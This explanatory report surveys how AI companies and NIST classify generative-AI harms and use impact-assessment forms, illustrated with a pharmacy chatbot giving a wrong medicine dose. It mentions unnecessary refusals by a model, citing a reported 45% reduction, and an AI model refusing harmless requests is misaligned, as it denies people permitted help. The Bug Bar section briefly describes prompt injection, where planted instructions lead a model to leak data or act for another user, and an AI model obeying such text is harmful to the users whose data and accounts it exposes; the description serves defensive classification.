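# Harm taxonomies and assessment checklists in generative AI product development, and whether users are consulted

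## What harm taxonomies, impact assessments and checklists are

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Companies that build products on it commonly keep written lists of the harms the products might cause, along with forms and checklists that their teams complete before release. The companies and the researchers who study them call this work responsible AI (RAI), which covers the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI products. Practitioners are the engineers, designers, product managers, policy staff and others in a company who help build or review an AI product.

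People often confuse harm with risk. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as a result that leaves people or their interests worse off, and risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how probable it is. It takes both definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body.

### Four documents and one wrong answer

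A harm taxonomy is a structured list of the kinds of harm a system may cause, usually with definitions and sometimes with severity levels. A usage policy is a set of rules on what users may not do with the product. An impact assessment is a form in which a team records a system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned responses. Microsoft has published its own. A checklist is a list of questions or actions that a team must work through at set points in development. They are easy to confuse, partly because the same harm can appear in all four.

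Suppose a software company builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's language model and sells it to a pharmacy chain. A parent asks the chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, and it replies with a dose that is too high.

| Document | What it might contain about the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| Harm taxonomy | Misinformation: false or poor information that leads to injury, for example in medicine. Severity: high. |
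| Usage policy | Users may not try to get round the chatbot's safety limits. |
| Impact assessment | The chatbot is for questions about orders, but parents may ask about doses. A wrong answer could injure a child. Planned response: pass every question about doses to a pharmacist. |
| Checklist | Has the team tested the chatbot on questions about doses? Does the transfer to a pharmacist work at night? Who approved the results? |

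The usage policy hardly helps here because it covers misconduct, and the parent used the product honestly and broke no rule. The taxonomy includes the harm, but its entry doesn't mention pharmacies or children, so someone has to notice that it applies to this product. That happens during the impact assessment, if it happens at all.

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a guide for product teams, provides sentence patterns for this step. Using the pattern for system errors, a team would write: "If the answering feature failed to function properly when used for questions about doses, then a child could experience an overdose." Other patterns cover unintended use (a pet owner asks about a dose for a dog) and misuse by a malicious actor (someone gets the chatbot to reveal a neighbour's prescriptions). Another covers intended use, where the product works as its builders wanted but still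 harms someone. For example, if the chain cuts its telephone staff because the chatbot works well, patients who cannot type will wait longer.

Passing the question to a pharmacist is a mitigation, a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Other mitigations include filters, design changes, warnings and limits on use. The team might have discovered the fault by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find and fix its faults. The release review is the internal check a product must pass before it becomes available. A completed form or checklist matters most if the reviewers can act on it.

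### Why generative AI makes the lists hard to write

A team can check every function of a program that calculates postage, but nobody can read all of a language model's possible answers in advance. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) explain in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* that a model computes probabilities over possible sequences of words, and that software then draws a sample from them. The chatbot can therefore give the right dose once and the wrong one later. Since a likely sentence need not be true, the wrong dose may be worded as fluently as the right one.

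The same model may also serve a law firm, a school and a dating service. RiskCards, a documentation method from *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), is based on the observation that some risks are shared across models and contexts while others are specific, and that a risk may become a harm only under certain conditions. For example, a model's tendency to state falsehoods is present in every product built on it, but it leads to an overdose only in a setting such as a pharmacy's product, where a parent may act on a false answer when giving medicine. A list of risks drawn up for a model therefore fits a product imperfectly. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about "downstream" practitioners, whose products run several types of model at once and can cause harms that depend heavily on the context of use.

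Uses also change after release. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, expect the harms of generative AI to shift as new uses emerge and bad actors find new methods. They cite a United Nations advisory body that called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand" but still wrote a list, intending it to be revised regularly.

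The supply chain also makes assessment harder. The software company in the example did not train the model and probably cannot inspect the training data, and the pharmacy chain knows even less. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, warns that those in charge of one part of the process often lack full visibility or control over the others. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users as future work.

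### History: the early lists, 2020 to 2023

The AI fairness checklists of about 2020, one of which researchers designed with practitioners, came before the present wave of generative products. They were written amid a debate about systems that sort, score or label people. According to Shelby and colleagues, two terms became dominant in that debate in 2017: allocative harm, where a system withholds opportunities or resources such as a job or a loan, and representational harm, where it reinforces the low standing of a social group. Neither term describes harm from incorrect information, such as a wrong dose of fever medicine, very well.

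Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then wrote a list for language models. They published a long report, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, and condensed it into the 2022 taxonomy. It contains 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
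- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

In the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, the wrong dose falls under material harm from false information in fields such as medicine or law. One mitigation they suggest is that the model could return a blank response to questions in sensitive domains.

They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". A risk counted as "observed" if there was evidence of it from a language model, even if no one had been injured. For example, part of the evidence for medical harm was a test in which a chatbot encouraged a fictitious patient towards suicide. One anticipated risk was that people would see conversational systems as human-like and rely on them where this is unsafe. This was an early category related to psychosocial risk, the risk that a product damages a person's mental health, relationships or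 independence, for example through emotional dependence.

In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues also traced each risk to its origin to identify remedies. A model can leak private data because that data is in its training set, so a developer can remove the data from the set, apply privacy techniques during training, or restrict access to the finished model. They also warned that measures against toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups. A team that addresses the harms on a list one at a time could easily miss this side effect.

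DeepMind's researchers identified the risks in workshops and discussions among themselves, then filled the gaps with a literature review. The taxonomy deals with raw models and leaves out risks that depend on a specific application, except for those of general conversational agents. The 2021 report described itself as a snapshot in time and called for "inclusive participatory methods" in later work. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many earlier documents, nonetheless used the taxonomy as its starting framework because it was among the most cited in the repository's review and covered areas that other taxonomies had in common.

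Shelby and colleagues, many of them at Google, instead sorted harms by what happens to people. They gathered 172 articles and frameworks, mostly academic, and grouped the harms in them into five types. Two are allocative and representational harms. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups, as when the pharmacy chatbot misunderstands customers who write in dialect. Interpersonal harms, such as harassment, affect relations between people, and social system harms affect society at large. They wrote for practitioners with minimal knowledge of harms.

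They acknowledged that their search largely missed the work of community groups and that the literature leaned towards European and Western views. They also conceded that a taxonomy "can hinder practitioners' imagination". A team with a list may stop looking for harms that are not on it, though a literature review cannot establish whether teams actually do this.

### Map, measure, manage

NIST's framework organizes these documents into a sequence of three functions: map, measure and manage. A fourth function, govern, applies to all three.

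Mapping means establishing the context. The chatbot team would write down the intended purpose, the likely users and what they expect, the laws that apply, and the risks of every component, including the model, which it did not build. It would then estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The company should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

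Measuring means choosing tests for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and running them before release and regularly afterwards. The team might count how many questions about doses get a wrong answer, and how many reach a pharmacist. Under the framework, the team should also record the risks it will not or cannot measure, which is useful because unmeasured harms otherwise tend to be overlooked. Managing means acting on the results by adjusting the system, reducing the impact, or withdrawing the system. Governing covers the policies, training and lines of responsibility that make somebody answerable for all this work.

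NIST states that the actions in its framework "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may choose among them according to their resources, so two companies can both follow the framework and do quite different things.

The framework is changing. According to a notice now posted above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a July 2025 White House plan tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. All three subjects have close counterparts in the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy, so what counts as a category of harm is partly a political decision. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the names of the four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 presidential order directed federal agencies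 to use in place of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### Whom a company might ask

In the pharmacy example, the parent is the user, the person who directly uses the finished product. The pharmacy chain is the customer, the business that buys or deploys it. The child is an affected non-user, someone who does not use the product but is affected by it. A paediatrician whom the software company hires to test the chatbot is an outside expert. These people know different things, so it would be a mistake to treat the opinion of the paediatrician or the pharmacy chain as the parent's.

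People affected by a product they don't use are easy to forget and apparently numerous. Li and colleagues examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people other than the user. They stress that public reports are a skewed sample, but a company that asked only its users would still probably miss many harms.

Stakeholder involvement is any way of bringing people with an interest in a system into its development, from surveys to shared decisions. In consultation, the company asks people for their views but makes the decisions itself. Participation gives people outside the company some influence over those decisions. If the software company surveys parents about the chatbot and then does as it thinks best, it has consulted them. If a panel of parents and pharmacists can stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses, the panel's members are participating. Reading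 chat logs is neither consultation nor participation, because the company hasn't asked the parents anything.

Official guidance largely lets companies decide whether to consult users. Under NIST's framework, users and affected communities are "consulted in support of assessments as necessary", depending on the organisation's own tolerance for risk. In Microsoft's guide, teams consider what customers and other stakeholders value and how the technology could hurt them. But a team member can do this exercise alone, without talking to those stakeholders, and the guide recommends collaborating with developers, designers, user researchers and others involved in building the product.

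People outside AI companies can also write harm taxonomies. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited a working group of more than 25 volunteers through an open call, drew on over 1,500 documented incidents and issues, and surveyed about 50 people who used their incident database. The resulting taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. The volunteers had real influence over the taxonomy, but this did not give them influence over any company's product.

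Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the lists work and whether users have any part in them. Published company documents can show what a company prescribes, while completed assessments and leaked internal rules can show what its teams wrote down and permitted. Interviews with practitioners bear on how people use the forms under deadlines, and experiments can test whether a team with a checklist finds more harms than a team without one. Researchers can use incident records to compare the harms on the lists with those people later reported. Surveys and interviews provide evidence of how often companies consult users, and recorded cases in which users took part provide evidence of whether consulting them changed a product.

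## What companies' published harm lists contain

Companies' published harm lists differ in what they classify. Some classify a system's outputs, such as hate speech. Others classify how people use a product, its effects on people, or faults in the system. The wrong dose from the pharmacy chatbot could appear on any of these lists: as false medical content (output), medical advice that no pharmacist has checked (use), a child's overdose (effect), or the model's capacity to produce fluent but false answers (fault). A company with only one of these lists may have no entry that fits what happened.

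### Lists of faults and outputs

Software companies use a "bug bar" to decide how serious a reported fault is. In August 2023 Microsoft's security response centre, which handles such reports, extended the company's bug bar to AI. The announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, presented the change as a way to cover vulnerabilities specific to AI.

Microsoft's public classification now has one half for security faults and another for content. Microsoft grades the security faults as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, depending on what an attacker could achieve. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model follows them. The fault is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user must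 first click on something.

The grade for a leak depends on how confidential the data is. Reconstructing individual records from a model's training data rates Important if the records are confidential, Moderate if they are for general business use and Low if they are public. Copying a confidential model rates higher than any of these, at Critical. Getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from the product's builder, doesn't count as a vulnerability.

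The content half has eleven categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- information integrity
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- incitement to violence
- inappropriate language
- fairness
- malicious uses
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material

None of these has a severity rating. Reviewers decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the model's response was, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), however, describes the Bug Bar as defining severity levels for both security vulnerabilities and content issues.

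A category's wording can exclude a harm that its title seems to include. Microsoft's "Information integrity" category covers false, misleading or incomplete content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". The wrong dose falls outside it because nobody intended the error. A reviewer might place it under self-harm, which extends to content that encourages behaviour likely to cause physical injury, but that would stretch the definition. Microsoft states that the list is incomplete and invites reports about societal harm, so the error might still be reported that way.

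Microsoft's general security guidance includes a supplement on machine-learning faults that is similarly limited. It covers only malicious failures, although the research behind it also dealt with accidental ones. This is reasonable for security staff, whose job is to stop attackers, but another list has to cover harms that involve no attacker.

### Lists of forbidden and restricted uses

Usage policies classify what people do with a product. The most detailed current example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including its model Claude, and Anthropic calls all these people and organizations "users". In the pharmacy example, that would include both the parent and the software company that built the chatbot.

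Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. The first, the Universal Usage Standards, lists prohibitions that apply to everyone under fifteen headings, including weapons, critical infrastructure, children's safety, privacy, disinformation, surveillance, fraud and sexually explicit content. Each heading covers specific acts. The list under "psychologically harmful conduct", for instance, prohibits promoting eating disorders, sharing intimate images without consent, coordinating harassment, and sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's own models.

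The second part allows certain high-risk uses on conditions. It covers recommendations in eleven areas:

- legal advice
- medicine
- finance
- credit
- insurance
- housing
- employment
- education and credentials
- access to healthcare
- public benefits and services
- legal status and the outcome of civil or administrative cases

The medical entry explicitly includes recommending a dose. If the pharmacy chatbot ran on Claude, a qualified person with the authority to change its answer would have to review it before the chatbot told a parent how much medicine to give a particular child. The company would also have to tell the parent that AI had produced the answer. General information about how a treatment works is exempt, as long as the chatbot doesn't apply it to a particular person's circumstances. A chatbot could easily go from general information to a recommendation in a single reply,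 for example by saying that a medicine lowers fever and then telling the parent to give five millilitres.

This part therefore goes beyond listing misconduct by giving the builder a duty that might have prevented the injury. Anthropic applies similar conditions to six kinds of physical action, from steering a vehicle where people may be present to adjusting a drug infusion. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review.

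The additional guidelines in the third part require chatbots that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Separate rules apply to products for minors, to agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools and browsers) and to software in Anthropic's directories.

Anthropic revises its harm list in response to misuse it has detected. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The rules against this were scattered, so the company gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that Anthropic had also removed journalism from its high-risk list and lifted its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political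 campaigns.

Anthropic attributes its yearly revisions to the models' changing capabilities and to feedback from customers. For the previous revision, its *Usage policy update* (2025) mentioned user feedback, along with product changes, regulation and enforcement priorities. "Feedback" could mean a complaint form or a long series of interviews, so these phrases are weak evidence that the company consulted anyone about the categories.

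Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified in December 2024) is much shorter, with twenty entries in four groups: dangerous or illegal activities, attacks on security, sexually explicit, violent or hateful material, and misinformation. Most of the misinformation entries apply only where someone acts "in order to deceive", which again leaves out honest error. One entry, which resembles Anthropic's second part, bans automated decisions that seriously damage individual rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, unless a human supervises them. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions, for example for artistic or scientific work or where the public benefit is much larger than the harm. It looks for violations using automated systems and human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page.

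OpenAI's latest revision took effect on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers, clearer requirements for high-stakes uses, and approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. The October 2025 versions suggest how the policies are structured. Under the heading "Protect people", OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned threats, the promotion of self-harm, sexual violence, terrorism, weapons development and illicit goods. An earlier copy from that month, also titled *Usage policies*, has a long list about minors that includes grooming, unhealthy dieting and dangerous challenges. Its "Empower people" section forbids manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. These headings refer to the people the company wants to protect, but the entries under them are things a user might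 do.

### Lists of effects on people

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) classifies harms by their consequences, as physical, psychological, economic or societal impacts, or impacts on individual autonomy (people's freedom to make their own decisions). For each, staff consider seven factors: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and how feasible mitigation is.

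Anthropic's factors become fairly concrete questions when applied to a chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine. How often does the chatbot make this mistake, and how many parents ask about doses? Are the children who receive the wrong dose especially vulnerable? Would the injury last? Did the chatbot's answer cause it, or did the parent misread a correct answer? Would an ordinary web search have led to the same mistake? Could the company simply send such questions to a pharmacist? But Anthropic published no scale, weights or worked scores, so an outsider can't tell whether two teams would reach the same judgement.

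Anthropic gave two examples of how it had used its framework. When Claude learned to operate computer interfaces, staff looked at banking software, where automation might help fraudsters, and at communication tools, where it might help with phishing. They then set stricter thresholds for enforcement and adopted a monitoring method that summarises activity in layers to protect privacy. In the second example, staff reviewed how Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled ambiguous requests, and the company reported 45% fewer unnecessary refusals. That figure measures how often the model declined harmless requests, not how much harm the framework prevented.

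Microsoft's harms modeling guide, discussed earlier, begins with people rather than impacts. It separates customers from non-customers, and its "direct and indirect stakeholders" include end users, clients, bystanders, institutions, past and future generations, and even historic buildings and sacred spaces. Children, older adults and minorities come under a separate heading for marginalized populations.

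The harm categories are on a companion page, "Types of harm", and teams may adapt them or add their own. This lets teams consider any effect they think of, which is an advantage over a fixed set of prohibitions, but nothing ensures that they will identify a given effect. Microsoft describes the exercise as a qualitative way to understand how large a harm might be, and the guide sets no minimum result.

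### Company-wide catalogues and NIST's twelve risks

Large companies also try to keep one catalogue of risks for all their products. Microsoft's central risk taxonomy tracks "dozens of risks", and the company's 2026 transparency report mentions security, privacy and psychosocial risks among the taxonomy's categories. Microsoft uses the taxonomy to support the risk assessments it requires of teams, and coordinates it with the Bug Bar so that staff can follow related problems before and after release.

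The report calls the entries "legal and policy risks". A legal risk may endanger the public, the company, or both, so the catalogue probably isn't the same as a list of harms to people. Teams also narrow it for each product. The developers of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, selected explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also labels uses. Restricted uses have specific limits, while unsupported uses are those the company did not design or test the system for. Sensitive uses receive extra review because foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

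The most explicit grading applies to catastrophic risks. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk for capabilities such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, and commits to pausing development if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate tiered system for a similar set of dangers. These frameworks and the Bug Bar grade extreme capabilities and security faults, but none of the company documents described here gives a public severity grade for an everyday harm such as the wrong dose.

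Google also has a risk taxonomy. Google (2024) reported that the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues had informed its pre-launch risk assessments, and Google (2025) said that more than 300 of its own research papers had informed its own taxonomy, evaluations and mitigations. Google also consults experts, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft draws on a somewhat wider range of sources. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped redesign its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that the catalogue supports, and Microsoft includes customer feedback among the ways it identifies risks.

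NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its general framework, provides a common yardstick for these lists. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), as the profile is also titled, defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model states with confidence
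- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts from the computing power that models need
- harmful bias, and homogenization, where outputs become too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement
- information integrity, such as large disinformation campaigns
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
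- value chain and component integration, such as the use of parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted

NIST deliberately mixes outputs, effects and faults in its list, labeling each risk by its outcome, object or source, whichever suits. The "confabulation" category fits a wrong dose well and doesn't require bad intent. The profile's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment.

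NIST's list of twelve risks has limits as a standard for comparison. It includes only risks for which evidence existed in 2024. NIST also concedes that judging harm requires a baseline, which is hard to choose when a system works better for one group than another. If the pharmacy chatbot serves dialect speakers badly but still saves them a phone call, people may disagree about whether it has harmed them. The roughly 35 pages of suggested actions mainly cover governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, because a public working group had concentrated on those subjects. Three of the twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are close to subjects that the White House told NIST to remove from the parent framework.

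The companies' public lists match these twelve categories most closely on weapons, hateful content, privacy, security and abusive imagery. They give less coverage to confabulation, over-reliance, environmental impacts and supply chains. Harms in this second group often have no wrongdoer, which makes them hard to list as prohibited acts.

| Document | Who wrote it | What it classifies | Main categories | Severity graded? | Mitigations attached? |
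|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms modeling guide | Microsoft | Effects on people | Stakeholder groups; harm types on a companion page | Qualitative judgement only | None listed in the guide |
| Central risk taxonomy | Microsoft | Legal and policy risks | Dozens, including security, privacy and psychosocial | Not stated | Supports required risk assessments |
| Bug Bar | Microsoft | System faults and outputs | Security vulnerabilities; eleven content categories | Security faults only | None; staff use it to sort reports |
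| Usage Policy (November 2026) | Anthropic | Uses | Fifteen groups of prohibitions; high-risk uses; additional guidelines | No grades, but separates banned from high-risk uses | Human review, disclosure and physical safety limits |
| Harm framework | Anthropic | Effects on people | Physical, psychological, economic, societal, autonomy | Seven factors, no published scale | General measures, such as testing and enforcement |
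| Prohibited Use Policy | Google | Uses | Illegal acts; security; sexual, violent or hateful material; misinformation | No | Human supervision of some automated decisions |
| Usage policies (October 2025 lists) | OpenAI | Uses | Protecting people, protecting minors, empowering people | No grades on banned uses | Approval for some government uses, since November 2026 |
| Generative AI profile | NIST, with a public working group | A mixture of outputs, effects and faults | Twelve risks | No | Suggested actions |

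### Three tests of what a list can register

Emotional dependence is hard for most of these lists to cover because it grows through ordinary use. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every night and slowly stops seeing his friends. If each reply is kind and harmless, a reviewer checking for bad outputs has nothing to flag. The man has broken no usage policy either. Anthropic bans products that use deceptive techniques with the intent of causing emotional harm, and OpenAI's 2025 rules banned exploiting vulnerabilities, but both rules require someone to be at fault. Telling him that the chatbot is AI may not help much, since he probably knows.

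Lists of effects cover the man's situation better. It fits Anthropic's psychological and autonomy impacts, and NIST includes emotional entanglement in its human-AI configuration category. Microsoft goes further and sets requirements for this risk. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers systems that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions, and it requires techniques that prevent human-like behaviour, boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and stronger safeguards for young people. OpenAI has separate taxonomies for sensitive conversations, so someone who read only its usage policies would underestimate what the company tracks.

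On labour, the lists cover decisions about individuals but miss changes in the amount of work. Anthropic attaches conditions to AI recommendations on hiring, dismissal, shifts, pay and performance. Those conditions wouldn't apply if the pharmacy chain closed its call centre because the chatbot worked well, since the policy exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. NIST mentions labour markets as an example of an effect beyond any single system, but doesn't make them one of its twelve risks. It noted in 2024 that few studies had examined generative AI's impact on them. A team could record the closure under Anthropic's economic impacts or with Microsoft's sentence pattern for intended use, but neither document specifies who should then act on it.

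Environmental effects are missing even more completely. NIST's profile and DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy have a category for them, but none of the company documents whose categories are public do. The nearest entry in Anthropic's policy only forbids making biological agents persist longer in the environment. A model's electricity and water use depends little on what a user asks for, so sorting outputs or uses won't identify it as a harm. Companies may account for environmental effects elsewhere, such as in sustainability reports, but a product team working through its harm list won't come across them.

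The results are more mixed for affected non-users. Usage policies protect them quite well from deliberate acts by users, such as harassment, stalking and fake intimate images. Anthropic's high-risk rules also protect job applicants and tenants who never use the product, and people standing near a machine. The child in the pharmacy example has weaker protection, because the required review exists for the person who might rely on the advice, here the parent, and helps the child only indirectly. Microsoft's guide at least explicitly includes bystanders. Protecting non-users matters because most of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined harmed people other than the user.

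Non-users are also less likely to correct an existing list. Anthropic invites people to report harmful outputs through a button in the product or by email. Someone who doesn't use the product doesn't have access to the button and may not know that Claude was involved.

### How far published lists can be trusted as evidence

Companies publish only part of the harm lists they use. Microsoft's catalogue has dozens of risks, but the company's transparency report names only three categories when describing it. In March 2026 OpenAI released safety policies for developers whose products serve teenagers, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) noted that these do not reflect the full extent of the company's internal policies. Meta's content rules for its chatbots became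 public only through a leak. The absence of a harm from a public list is therefore weak evidence that the company has not considered it internally.

A published rule may also have exceptions that outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the possible harms. The terms of such a contract could matter more to the people affected than the published rule.

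Publishing a harm list also doesn't show that a product team opened it. The closest evidence of use in these sources is two examples chosen by Anthropic and some totals from Microsoft. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for guidance and more than 450 cases for sensitive-use review. Microsoft also reports that employees now answer a small set of factual questions, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. A team could complete this process without reading the taxonomy behind it.

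## How assessment forms link harms to tests, mitigations and release decisions

A harm list affects a product only if somebody applies it and acts on the result. Companies use assessment forms to make this happen, and Microsoft has published an unusually full set. Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires every team building an AI system to complete an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Microsoft redesigned the Standard in 2026, but the 2022 documents are still the most detailed guide to the procedure.

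### Completing the Impact Assessment Template

Microsoft (2022) also published the form, the Impact Assessment Template, so the software company with the pharmacy chatbot could use it too. The company's team would first name the system, the authors and the reviewers, and describe the product in plain language. They would then list the release dates, the planned countries and languages, and how customers will receive the product.

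Next, the team lists the intended uses. Each entry states who will use the system, for what task and where, for example a customer at home checking whether an order is ready. The team repeats the whole second part of the form for each intended use, but uses it hasn't designed or tested for go into a single box further on. If the pharmacy team puts questions about doses in that box, it may never work out whom a wrong answer could hurt.

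In its guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) demonstrates this sorting with five uses of an imaginary system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Allocating beds and scheduling shifts are intended uses. Denying treatment because the system predicts a full hospital is an unsupported use, and so is denying insurance benefits for stays longer than predicted. Hacking into the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse.

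For each intended use, the team explains why the system is fit for its purpose. The guide suggests asking why the system is a better solution than the alternatives and what evidence would show this. The evidence can come from focus groups, surveys or conversations with experts, but also from marketing reports or usage data, so the pharmacy team could complete this field without talking to any parents.

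The team then lists the stakeholders, with possible benefits and harms for each. The guide has ten prompts for identifying stakeholders. Six cover people who deal with the system directly, including end users, the people it evaluates and malicious actors. Four cover people it affects indirectly, such as family members and bystanders. In the hospital example, one team member suggests that patients are the end users, but a colleague objects that the staff operate the system, so the team records patients as "decision subjects". The team lists one possible benefit for patients, that knowing the likely length of stay could help them arrange childcare, and one possible harm, that they might recover badly if a wrong prediction cut the stay short. These guesses are sensible, but the team brainstorms them without any patients taking part.

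Under fairness, the team considers whether the system might work worse for some groups, distribute resources or opportunities unequally, or stereotype, demean or erase people. It names the groups it will prioritise and explains how the system might affect each one. For the pharmacy chatbot, these groups could include customers who write in dialect.

Four multiple-choice questions follow, about the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task, the role of humans and the complexity of the setting. The template gives writing prose in response to prompts as its example of the most difficult kind of task, one for which "there may be no clearly incorrect answer", although some prompted prose, such as advice on a dose of medicine, can be clearly incorrect. The five options for the role of humans range from staff who only deal with system alerts to staff who must approve every output before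 anything happens.

The third part of the form covers adverse impact. The team records the system's known limitations, its predictable failures and the ways people might misuse it, by accident or on purpose. The guide recommends thinking like a hacker, imagining a very negative news story, and considering what a non-expert might assume about the system. This last prompt could help a team notice that it had overlooked doses, since a parent might well assume that a pharmacy's chatbot knows about medicine. In the fourth part, the team describes the data it needs and whether any existing data sets are suitable.

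### From a harm to a requirement

In the fifth part, the team gathers all the harms into a table that lists each harm with the matching goal in the Standard and initial ideas for a mitigation. The Standard has seventeen goals, nine of which apply to every AI system. If a goal fits the harm, that goal's requirements become the expected mitigation.

The hospital team, for instance, worries that patients on low incomes may have gone home early because they couldn't afford to stay. A system trained on their records might predict short stays for similar patients, leaving them without beds they need. The team matches this harm to the goal on allocating resources. It plans to compare the system's predictions for low-income and other patients, and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity.

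Several of Microsoft's goals apply to the risk that the pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose. The goal on reliability and safety would require the team to document an acceptable error rate and test the chatbot against it. Under the goal on failures, the team would have to design out each predictable failure likely to hurt someone where possible, and otherwise build a fallback, such as a transfer to a pharmacist. The team would also have to record how long it would take to switch off a feature everywhere if an unexpected fault appeared.

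The harms table has no columns for likelihood, severity, tests, a responsible person or a deadline, so teams have to rank harms some other way. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a lesson for outside developers, compares harms by likelihood and impact, using a kitchen assistant as an example. The assistant might give a cooking time that leaves food undercooked, or provide a recipe for a lethal poison. The poison would have the greater impact, but bad cooking times would probably come up far more often. Microsoft leaves the final ranking to discussion within the development team, which may consult policy or legal experts.

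The guide bases its prompts for finding harms on the same goals that later supply the mitigations. This makes it easy to match harms to mitigations, but it can also narrow the search for harms. For example, the guide has no prompt about a chatbot's electricity use and no goal that would reduce it, so the team would have to think of both the harm and the mitigation on its own.

The last step is sign-off. At a minimum, the product manager verifies that the form is complete, and the team obtains any other approvals its part of the company requires. Reviewers confirm a statement in the sign-off table that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise within the team. The table has no equivalent statement that the mitigations are adequate, although reviewers can add comments.

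### Sensitive Uses and who decides

On the form, the team answers yes or no to each of Microsoft's three criteria for sensitive uses: effects on legal position or life opportunities, significant injury, and restrictions on human rights. If any answer is yes, the team must report the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for review. The pharmacy team should answer yes for injury even if it regards questions about doses as misuse, but it can only do so if it has thought of users asking those questions.

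The review is older than the Standard. A working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, proposed the criteria in 2017, according to *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide*. The Office of Responsible AI now runs the process.

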